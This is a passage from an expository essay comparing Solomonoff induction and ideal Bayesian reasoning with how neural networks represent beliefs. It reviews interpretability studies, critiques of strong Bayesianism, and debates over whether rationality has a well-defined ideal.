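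The exact learner lost a correct answer once for every nine it gained, always within the first two examples, and recovered every time. The language models lost one for every two they gained, and on 24% of the tasks that a model had solved at some point, its final answer was wrong. Part of this may be noise, since copies of the same model served in different ways agreed only weakly on which tasks they got right. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that another prior could produce more reversals than theirs. In both model families where they could compare stages of training, the version trained to follow instructions lost correct answers more often than the original. Falck and colleagues had suggested that instruction training might explain why GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips.

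Ozelim and Zenil also look for a result that doesn't depend on their prior. A Bayesian learner that gives the true program a prior weight of $w$ can lose at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits on that program's entire output. In 86.7% of nearly 24,000 cases, the models lost more than 10 bits, so an equivalent Bayesian learner would have to give the true program a weight below 1 in 1,024. This is a weak restriction, because the fixed reference, which learns nothing, loses about 10.3 bits on an average string from this set, and a prior spread over millions of programs could easily give each one a weight below one thousandth.

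Ozelim and Zenil propose testing three groups of models to separate a model's prior from its updating. The first group would get the usual prompt, the second would get a full description of the machine, the prior and the limits, and the third would get that description plus the rules for choosing the tasks.

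## In what sense are the beliefs of both messy?

Trained networks and ideal reasoners are both messy inside, so disorder in a network doesn't show that it is far from the ideal. Solomonoff's learner is an infinite collection of weighted programs that fit the past data but differ in their predictions. A network is a collection of partial *features*, patterns of activity that each track some aspect of the input. A language model has billions of weights, and many of its units respond to odd mixtures of topics and word forms.

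This argument removes an objection to networks, but it isn't evidence that they approximate the ideal well. If good and bad approximations look equally disorderly, finding disorder in a network doesn't change the odds that it is a good one. A network with random weights, for example, is disorderly but has learned nothing. "Messy" also has at least five meanings, and the ideal learner and the network are alike in only some of them.

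| Meaning of "messy" | Solomonoff's learner | Trained network | Are they alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated rule of learning | No: one formula, though uncomputable | No: a short update rule | Yes, neither is messy |
| Complicated state of belief | Yes: infinitely many programs | Yes: up to billions of weights | Yes |
| Uneven change | Yes: when plausible programs fail | Yes: in training and in context | Yes, but the causes differ |
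| Incoherent probabilities | No, once normalised | Often, in language models | No |
| Contents that are hard to read | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

### Short rules and long results

Solomonoff's rule for prediction fits on one line, although nobody can carry it out. Gradient descent takes a few lines of code. A real training recipe also specifies the network's design, the learning rate and much else, but even a megabyte of instructions is only 8 million bits, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 112 billion at 16 bits each. Most of the information in those weights comes from the data and the random starting values, so a short rule can produce a complicated network. Solomonoff induction and neural networks are alike in having short rules, but the likeness is weak, since the device that counts heads and flips has a short rule too.

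The ideal learner's state is also long, because infinitely many programs fit the data no matter how much arrives. But that state depends only on the data and the universal machine, whereas a trained network's weights also depend on the random values they started from.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

An ideal learner with very few hypotheses can have complicated beliefs too. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Suppose a learner knows this cycle but not the current position in it, so it gives each position probability 1/3. If a 1 arrives, it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came out as 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The learner therefore gives probability 2/3 to the next bit being random and 1/3 to it being the fixed 0. If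 another 1 follows, it must be the random bit, so the learner is certain that a 0 comes next.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Shai and colleagues call this point a *belief state*. Write it as a row of probabilities $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process, when in hidden state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Bayes' rule then moves the point to

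$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief state contains more information than the prediction for the next bit. A learner that has seen nothing and one that has seen 01 both assign a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being 0, but only the second can be certain that the bit after that will be 0. Training only on next-token prediction still favors a network that distinguishes the two situations, because the difference affects its loss one step later.

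For many processes, the reachable points form an intricate pattern. The pattern is a fractal for a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states that each favour their own token. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and recorded its *residual stream*, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to at every position. They fitted a linear map from these numbers to the exact probabilities of the three hidden states. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. A map fitted to beliefs shuffled among the inputs sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

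Another process emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, whereas differences in next-token prediction explained only 31%. The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, and any single layer would have looked much less orderly.

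These results are the best support for the claim that disorder is uninformative, because an untidy cloud of activity had the shape of exact Bayesian belief. However, the evidence is that the shape matches the one theory had predicted, and the untidiness adds nothing to it. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses these representations to update. They mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear map isn't the only possible way to store beliefs.

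Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 builds its beliefs. Bayes' rule works through the tokens one after another, while attention handles them all at once and adds up the results. If $\pi$ is the belief before any data and $b_s$ is what the token at position $s$ alone implies about the current state, the attention layer computes approximately

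$$\pi + \sum_s (b_s - \pi)$$

For two 1s in a row in the earlier cycle, this sum gives a probability of 2/3 that the cycle is back at its start, while exact updating gives 1. In the trained network, as the theory predicted, a token's influence shrank by a constant factor with each step of distance, about 0.55 in one setting. The activity after attention formed a fractal that differed from that of the exact beliefs, and the next layer brought it close to them. The form and cause of this departure from Bayes' rule inside the network are both known.

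### From toy processes to ordinary text

Shai and colleagues studied processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They point out that for natural language, an exact belief state would need more numbers than the residual stream contains, so a network would have to compress it. If the world consists of independent parts, this compression can lose no information. For example, five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, and a belief about them takes 242 numbers. Storing a separate belief about each process takes only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes this reduction and proposes that transformers keep the separate beliefs in perpendicular directions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the reduction to two agents that respond to each other, if their states start out uncorrelated.

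Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models that had never been trained on hidden Markov processes. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from one of 40 such processes, 30 of which they had newly designed. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear maps fitted to activity late in the sequence recovered the exact beliefs about the hidden state well, explaining between 83% and 99% of the variation in the best layer, depending on the language model and the process.

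A score of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear map from thousands of numbers can find structure almost anywhere. In three of the four families of processes, a map could recover much of the belief that the full process would imply even when the input had no links between letters, or only links between neighbours. The interventions are stronger evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the encoded belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief implies, which did not happen with a random belief. The results leave open whether the models use any part of the belief beyond what the next prediction requires.

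The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's outputs were also often less accurate than a linear readout from its middle layers. For most processes, the model predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. So a model can have a fairly good Bayesian belief internally and still make worse predictions than that belief supports.

Text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. As a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbour on an imaginary ring. A transformer with 110 million weights then learned from the text alone. A linear readout of its activity explained 49% of the variation in the exact Bayesian beliefs. It identified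 the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the ring and the writing model's probabilities.

The comparison network learned from text in which a switch could lead to any of the other seven directions, so it had no ring to learn, yet it reached 41% and an accuracy of about 52%. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising a direction by its effect on the words, and only the remaining eight points can reflect knowledge of how the hidden variable moves. Before the first switch, when that knowledge is useless, the two networks did equally well, as expected.

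*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for belief states that nobody had deliberately put into a network. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped 16,384 such features from the language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If a shape represents a real belief, the activity's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did, going by the published p-values.

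Only one of the five also worked well when Levinson used it to steer the model. That one, which seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person, had a steering score of 0.419, not far above the 0.358 of the best random group. It also failed the prediction test for points in the middle of the triangle, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. So far there is little direct evidence of belief states for ordinary text, and the strong results come from processes that researchers built.

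### Addition on a circle

Messy weights can also contain a compact algorithm. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer had learned this task by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

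They used sums modulo 59. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a Clock gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{59}\right)$$

where $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The correct answer scores 1, but whatever the value of $k$, some wrong answer scores 0.994. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a network avoids this imprecision by adding on several circles at once. With $k$ equal to 3, 17 and 44, which are the values in one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, no wrong answer averages more than about 0.65 by this formula.

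That network did not seem to be a Clock, however. Zhong and colleagues had fixed its attention to weight both inputs equally, and it appeared to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, a method they call the Pizza. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. The Pizza multiplies the Clock's score by $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/59)|$, which is close to zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's output for each circle, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

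Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums had arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some networks had placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the division into Clocks and Pizzas. They analysed hundreds of networks, treating all the units that share a value of $k$ as one group. The first-layer units in both kinds of network respond with the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, and the two waves nearly always line up. This alignment produces the Pizza's midpoint pattern, and they conclude that Clocks do not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition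 in Neural Networks* (2025) also interprets both as one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. There is a good case that the networks with circles share a single method. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem assumes units with this wave-like response, so it doesn't settle what the networks without circles do.

Solomonoff's learner would keep every program that gives the right sums, including a Clock program, a Pizza program and a plain lookup table, with the same relative weights as in the prior. A network has only what training produced, which may be several imperfect copies of one method whose errors partly cancel. Both are messy, but only the ideal learner has a weight for every alternative.

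These networks also handle only 3,481 possible inputs, and the researchers understood the task completely before they looked inside. Finding compact methods in them doesn't show that the weights of a large language model contain equally compact methods for everything it does.

### Programs and plain beliefs

One objection is that the Solomonoff learner's posterior predicts observations but contains no statements about the world, and so no plain belief such as "electrons exist". Its weights belong to programs, and a program is a list of instructions such as "add 1 to this register". No instruction mentions electrons. Equations don't state what they are about either. $F = ma$ and $P = IV$ have the same form, and physics teachers have to explain that one is about force and the other about electrical power. A programmer can name a variable MASS, but the program runs just as well if the name is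 nonsense.

Leike and Hutter defined a belief about ravens by adding up the weights of certain programs. One could do the same with all programs that simulate electrons, but someone would first have to decide which programs those are, and the theory doesn't specify this. One program might calculate with particles and another with fields, and the two might make identical predictions forever. The learner would then divide its belief between them by length alone, and a different universal machine could reverse which program is shorter.

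Even what the ideal learner believes about observations is hard to determine. Its hypotheses are programs, and Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. A network is easier to examine in this respect, because if it takes a limited number of tokens it has only finitely many possible inputs, and one could in principle try them all.

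The objection is a problem for anyone who treats the posterior as an account of what a scientist believes, but it doesn't affect Solomonoff induction as a method of prediction. It also supports the comparison with networks, because in both cases the reader has to supply the interpretation. Shai and colleagues could find beliefs in a network's activity because they had built the process and knew its hidden states. Levinson had no such knowledge for Gemma and could only guess what the corners of a triangle represented.

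### Coherence and duplicated knowledge

Ideal learners and neural networks both change unevenly, but this similarity is looser. The ideal learner's beliefs jump when evidence rules out a plausible program, while a network in training can change abruptly without any new evidence.

The ideal learner's beliefs are complicated, but they cannot be incoherent in the way a language model's can. However long the list of programs, the ideal learner calculates every probability from the same set of weights, so after normalisation its answers must agree. A language model works out its answer to each question separately, and nothing in its design forces the answers to agree. The ideal learner cannot have the guaranteed betting losses and drifting probabilities found in language models, so the complexity of its beliefs does not excuse these faults.

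Neural networks may also be disordered in how they represent what they learn. In a 2025 position paper, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture, some found by an open-ended evolutionary search and others trained by gradient descent on the same pictures. Each unit's behaviour is itself an image, so one can see how the network builds its picture. Both kinds of network produced the same outputs, but the evolved ones were built largely from reusable parts, while the trained ones had what Kumar and colleagues call a *fractured, entangled representation*. A fractured representation handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and an entangled one mixes up things that ought to be independent.

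Solomonoff's prior penalizes fracture. A program that contains two copies of a 100-bit routine, instead of reusing one, is nearly 100 bits longer, so its weight is almost $2^{100}$ times smaller. Such programs stay in the mixture but contribute very little. If a network stores one fact in several places, training may correct one copy but not the others, and the network could then give conflicting answers to related questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture also limits large models, but their experiments don't test this. The incoherence of language models is consistent with their suspicion, but habits picked up from text and later training could equally explain it.

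## Does the ideal explain or guide thinking under limits?

A learner with limited time and memory can't apply Bayes' rule to every hypothesis. Some writers think the ideal still explains why such a learner succeeds or fails, and that anyone who wants to reason better should try to get closer to it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) disputes both claims in *Against strong bayesianism*, though he doesn't object to Bayesian statistics as a set of tools.

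### A perfect player that doesn't think

Ngo starts with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which consists only of a giant lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every series of inputs that could arrive within a million years, Blockhead would act like a superintelligent agent for that long. Nobody could build it, because even if only one bit arrived every second, covering the first five minutes would take about $2\times10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Ngo's main complaint is that Blockhead does nothing like thinking, so studying it would teach us little about machines that do.

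He thinks the same of an ideal Bayesian. To be sure of having the truth on its list, it needs every possible program, and to update, it has to work out what each of those worlds would have done up to now. Simulating every possible universe is, in his view, a different kind of operation from reasoning, even if the two agree in the limit of infinite computation. (One commenter replied that simulating future worlds feels a lot like thinking.)

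Ngo is right that equal answers don't imply a shared mechanism, but the comparison with Blockhead seems too harsh. Whoever fills in Blockhead's table must already know the best actions. Solomonoff's rule fits on one line and has consequences that nobody put in by hand, such as the limit on total error. Bayes' rule also computes intermediate probabilities, which Blockhead's table doesn't, and researchers have found these probabilities inside transformers trained on small hidden Markov processes.

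### The engine that nobody can build

In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky takes the opposing view that probability theory is a set of laws, and holds that it will explain both the successes and the failures of any approximation. For example, linear regression fits data with the straight line that a Bayesian would consider most probable if the noise followed a bell curve and all lines were equally likely beforehand. Statisticians often get better predictions by penalising steep slopes. This penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on a flat line, so it should help when steep slopes are less common. However, every predictor matches some prior, so such an explanation is informative only if there is independent reason to accept the prior.

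Yudkowsky compares the ideal to a Carnot engine, the most efficient engine possible between a hot and a cold reservoir. If their temperatures above absolute zero are $T_h$ and $T_c$, no engine can turn more than

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat it takes in into work. At 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but knowing the limit helps engineers who build real ones.

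The analogy holds well when researchers choose the source of the data themselves. The exact Bayesian predictor then has the lowest possible average loss, and they can measure in bits how far a network falls short of it. The analogy is weaker for ordinary text. An engineer can calculate the ideal limit from two thermometer readings, but researchers can't calculate the lowest possible loss on text because nobody knows the right prior, and Solomonoff's prior is no substitute for a measurement.

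A Carnot engine also has to run infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. In 1975 the physicists Curzon and Ahlborn calculated the efficiency of a simple model engine at the speed that gives the most power. Their result was $1-\sqrt{T_c/T_h}$, or 29% for the same two temperatures. For a coal-fired power station at West Thurrock in England, Carnot's limit was 64%, their formula gave 40% and the actual efficiency was 36%. Like Carnot's theory, Solomonoff induction leaves out time, and a theory that includes time may be a much better guide to real learners.

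Other critics of Ngo pointed out that scientists learn from infinite limits all the time. Computer scientists, for example, compare algorithms by how their running times grow on very large inputs. Ngo replied that he knew no general rule for which idealisations would be useful. Where no tested theory exists, he said, people easily overrate the mathematics they have, because proofs look like progress. Ignoring constant factors usually works when comparing algorithms, but the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are useless in practice.

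### Consulting every chess player

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* that good practical methods don't approximate the ideal at all. The argument starts from the set of strategies that an agent could run. The rule "find the best strategy in this set, given what you have seen, and follow it" does about as well as the best strategy, but usually no agent could run it. Solomonoff induction has the same form, except that it averages over computable predictors instead of searching for the best one, and it isn't itself computable.

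Any averaging or preference for simplicity that a real agent can carry out therefore happens within one of the practical strategies. The ideal theory covers only the extra benefit of doing these things in ways that no computer could. A strong chess player may, without consulting anyone, choose much the same moves as the rule "consult all possible players and weight their advice by past results" would produce.

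One reply was that perfect chess also requires an impossible search, through every continuation to the end of the game, yet a program can play decently by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the resulting positions. nostalgebraist answers that many different series can approach the same optimum, and that some are much better than others when cut short. For example, ten terms of the series $4-\frac{4}{3}+\frac{4}{5}-\dots$ for π give 3.04, while John Machin's formula of 1706 gives 3.1416 after four terms. Both approximate π, so approximating π can't be what makes Machin's formula work better.

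An impossible method leads to a practical one for some problems but not others. With unlimited computing power, one could sort a list by trying every order until one was right, but twenty names have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, needs fewer than 100 comparisons and isn't based on the exhaustive search. Among prediction methods, the speed prior came from modifying Solomonoff's sum, while transformers came from research on machine translation.

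An ideal formulation can still help people diagnose failures. Software that tracks a moving depth camera can't solve the full problem, so engineers assume that simple transformations, such as shifts and rotations, account for most of the difference between two views. If the software fails, they know which assumption to check first.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a more basic difficulty, which is that a reasoner that is part of its world is smaller than that world and so can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its hypotheses therefore can't include the true world, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that it needs some reasoning other than Bayesian updating.

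### When getting closer makes things worse

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and after 100 tosses someone swaps it for one that lands heads 10% of the time. A learner assumes the coin's bias is fixed and initially treats all biases as equally likely. If it has seen 90 heads in the first 100 tosses and 2 in the next 20, exact updating gives another head a probability of 93/122, or 0.76. A learner with the same assumptions that uses only the last 20 tosses gives 3/22, or 0.14, which is close to the true value of 0.10. The expected loss on the next toss is 1.90 bits for exact updating and 0.48 bits for the forgetful learner.

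The ideal requires a list that includes the true source and the use of all the evidence. Here the list is incomplete, and a learner that still uses all the evidence does worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described such cases in general terms in 1956, in what is known as the *theory of the second best*. If one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. People sometimes cite this as proof that one shouldn't get as close to an ideal as possible, but Schwarz questions that inference in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. The coin example supports only the weaker conclusion that getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement.

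Yudkowsky would answer that the forgetful learner benefits from a hidden assumption that coins may change, and that an exact Bayesian with the same assumption in its prior would do at least as well. This is correct, and it explains why forgetting helps. But it assumes that the learner has thought of swaps and has enough compute to consider every possible time for one, so it doesn't help a learner that fails to meet either condition.

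A fallible reasoner may also need rules that an ideal one does not. Schwarz's *DiPaolo on second best epistemology* gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill. Someone who never makes mistakes in division would waste time checking the answer, while the rest of us should sometimes check. Ngo makes a similar point with an imaginary character who takes the advice to be more Bayesian literally. She stops testing her hypotheses with predictions made in advance, because an ideal Bayesian can update just as well afterwards. People need such tests because, once they know the result, they tend to find reasons why they expected it.

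Ngo suspects that people mostly appeal to the ideal to justify habits they endorse for other reasons. One commenter offered a counterexample from work on a spelling checker. Its code combined a prior with evidence, although nobody there still knew this. Someone had fitted two exponents in the formula separately, and the commenter saw no Bayesian reason for them to differ. The commenter investigated and found that the test data overlapped with the training data. Fixing this improved the checker. The Bayesian form of the calculation had shown the commenter where to look, though any statistician would object to the overlap.

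### Staffel on degrees of incoherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel defends approximating the ideal, though she showed in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (2017) that non-ideal agents don't always get the best results by forming new beliefs with ideal rules. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), she argues that coherence comes in degrees, which we can measure by how far a person's probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones.

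The Dutch book example about the share price illustrates this. Someone assigns a probability of 0.60 to the price rising and 0.50 to it not rising, so they can be made to lose 10 cents whatever happens. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of the two probabilities. The total is 0.41 if the price rises and 0.61 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, has totals of 0.405 and 0.605. Switching to that pair improves accuracy in both cases and removes the certain loss. Moving only part of the way gives part of both benefits.

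The guarantee covers only this direct way of becoming more coherent. Cutting the second probability to 0.40 also makes the pair coherent, but the total error is then 0.72 if the price doesn't rise. Konek argues in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that Staffel's strategy still needs a small adjustment. Staffel's result also doesn't solve the problem with the swapped coin, where the learner that used all the tosses had coherent probabilities but was badly wrong.

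Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled* (2021) that Staffel limits her theory to evaluating thinkers and doesn't tell them how to change their minds. Jackson found this slightly disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. Bayes' rule isn't defined for incoherent starting probabilities, so De Bona and Staffel extended a Dutch book argument in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) to find a property that plans for updating should have in that case.

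Coherence can also have a price in accuracy, according to *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. Suppose that a buyer is choosing between three cars:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car has coherent preferences but will give up three stars of safety to save $1,200. A more sensible rule ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety. It picks A over B and B over C, but C over A, so the preferences are circular. This conflicts less with Staffel's theorem than it seems to, because the theorem compares sets of probabilities, whichever method produced them, while the tradeoff concerns the choice of method. A person can improve an incoherent set of beliefs without having a quick, coherent method that would have produced better ones.

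### Counting the cost of thinking

Another approach is to include the limits in the definition of rationality. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did this in 1995 with *bounded optimality*. For a machine $M$ and a class of environments $E$, let $V(p,M,E)$ be the average value that program $p$ achieves when it runs on $M$. The bounded-optimal program is

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p}V(p,M,E)$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that $M$ can run. This program may reason badly by Bayesian standards, so long as no other program on the same machine does better on average. By definition the machine can run it, though finding it may be extremely hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program on the original machine.

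This account still uses the ideal to judge programs. The designer averages over environments with weights that act as a prior, but the program itself doesn't need to represent or update one.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in *resource-rational analysis* (2020). A researcher specifies the problem the mind has to solve, the strategies available and the resources each one uses. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances performance against resource use, and compares it with what people do. Suppose the exact posterior gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and its rival 0.3. A reasoner who could calculate this would always choose the first and be right 70% of the time. A reasoner who can only draw samples from the posterior, and goes with the majority, is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 63% with five. If a right answer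 earns 1 point and each sample subtracts 0.02, one sample is best. The reasoner then gives the less probable answer 30% of the time, which looks irrational only if we ignore the effort of sampling.

Researchers can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal if they are free to choose the penalties for thinking, much as they can by choosing the prior. The analysis is a real test only when they have independent evidence about those penalties.

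Griffiths and colleagues have also argued that Bayesian models and neural networks needn't compete. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. Bayesian models describe the problem and its best solution, while neural networks are candidates for the procedure. On this view, Ngo is right that an ideal Bayesian doesn't reason as we do, but this isn't an objection to the ideal because it was never meant to describe the procedure.

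Thinking about the problem a learner is trained to solve can produce predictions that might fail. Without such predictions, this defence would be empty, because researchers could blame every mismatch on the procedure. In 2023 Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text would be influenced by how probable an answer is as text, even in a task with only one right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. An exact Bayesian that knew the cipher would have been equally accurate in both cases, because the coded message determines the answer. The researchers could thus predict the direction of the errors from the training problem, but explaining why the model made them at all requires an account of its procedure.

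### Science without a fixed list

Leon Lang, who has a master's degree in AI, defends Solomonoff induction as an account of how science works. In his view, scientists concentrate on simple hypotheses and reweigh them as evidence comes in, as Solomonoff induction does. He adds that the theory is precise, that anyone can approximate its weights, and that it provably predicts well if the world is computable.

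Kaarel Hänni, who raised the parity objection to gradient descent, replied that a scientific theory isn't much like a program that prints observations. A theory introduces kinds of things, such as massive objects, and questions about them, such as where they are and what forces act between them. It helps with particular problems but is nearly useless for predicting, say, the brightness of one pixel on a laptop screen. Even for textbook problems, students need skills and common sense that the theory leaves out. He added that scientists create new things to study, as when people built the electric circuits to which Kirchhoff's laws apply, and that they invent instruments, statistical methods and mathematical concepts such as the derivative.

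Most importantly, Hänni says, progress seldom comes from choosing among well-specified hypotheses. Michael Faraday, for example, looked at iron filings around a magnet and began to talk about lines of force, which was a new way of thinking. Bayes' rule has no step for inventing new hypotheses, so a learner that considers only straight lines will never arrive at a parabola, however many points from one it updates on.

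The history of general relativity shows the same gap. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein explained the difference with general relativity in 1915, physicists took this as strong support for the theory, although the evidence was more than fifty years old. A Solomonoff learner would have had programs for general relativity on its list in 1859 and raised their weights then. People have to work out what old evidence implies for a newly invented theory.

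Lang said he was glad to have learned from his critics and was content that such a "north star" exists at all. Hänni's examples don't show that Solomonoff's learner would predict badly. It never needs a new concept, because its list already includes every computable one, and a pure predictor isn't meant to build circuits. Scientists, by contrast, can consider only a few hypotheses at a time, so they have to invent new ones.

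## Is rational or general cognition a well-defined target?

Lang's "north star" depends on the assumption that good reasoning has one definite form, which real learners can approach more or less closely. Ngo had already questioned this in September 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality", according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*.

He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a few simpler traits, because it depends on practically the whole body, the genes and the surroundings. Thick fur, for example, helps in snow but is a burden in a desert. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum. Such a realist finds it natural that there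 is an ideal way to make decisions, or that a given body of evidence supports one correct degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computation.

Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, mainly because every example of intelligence we know of is messy, including brains, the concepts people reason with, and neural networks. He admitted that people handle many problems evolution never prepared them for, which suggests they have some general ability. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and that doesn't mean an equation can define their fitness.

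The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that fitness has a perfectly good mathematical theory, in which it means the expected number of descendants. Suppose one variant of an organism leaves 1.1 descendants for every one its rival leaves. If it starts as 1% of the population, it will reach half in about 48 generations. The 1.1 has to come from observation because, as Ngo says, nobody can calculate fitness from simpler traits. But Kosoy is right that biologists can still prove things about fitness.

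Kosoy's main argument is that a theory of intelligence would describe the whole space of possible minds. The human brain is one arbitrary point in that space, full of accidents of evolution and peculiarities of its hardware. She compares this to a theory of planets, which can be fairly simple and explain which shapes of continent are possible or likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, one continent among countless possible ones.

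This is a good answer to the argument from mess, but it doesn't show that a simple theory of minds exists. Kosoy argued that rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, since people need rules of reasoning to find physical theories at all, and that Occam's razor should therefore lead us to expect a simple theory of rationality. Ngo answered that mathematics lets us analyse tic-tac-toe but is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe. He seems right, because needing reasoning to discover physics doesn't make reasoning simple.

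### Better algorithms and longer ones

The commenter cousin_it, who had sided with Kosoy until reading Ngo's essay, objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and gave matrix multiplication as an example. The school method multiplies two $n \times n$ tables of numbers in about $n^3$ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger tables can be divided repeatedly into smaller blocks and multiplied the same way, which lowers the exponent to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, this takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Later methods have an exponent below 2.4 but are far more complicated. If better reasoning also requires more complicated algorithms, the best reasoners may have no short description.

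Kosoy saw two possibilities. A reasonably simple method may get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible exponent, or there may be an endless series of better but longer methods that are increasingly hard to find, and mathematicians may be able to prove this. In either case they would understand how hard the problem is, and she expects intelligence to be understandable in that sense. She wants a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on program length and available computation.

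Prediction has a theorem of this second kind. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that if a computable predictor can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits, the predictor must be at least roughly $n$ bits long. The proof uses Putnam's diagonal sequence, which can be generated by the predictor's own program plus a short loop. If the predictor were much shorter than $n$ bits, this sequence would be among those it must learn, but it gets every bit of the sequence wrong.

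Legg also proved that for large enough $n$, a given system of mathematical axioms cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then run that predictor. The short program would itself be a powerful predictor, which the first theorem rules out. So cousin_it's worry is justified, since powerful predictors are long and hard to prove things about. But the theorem is short, as Kosoy said it might be.

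Length is also only one constraint on a predictor. A short predictor that tries every program within a time limit can learn all the sequences those programs produce, but only extremely slowly.

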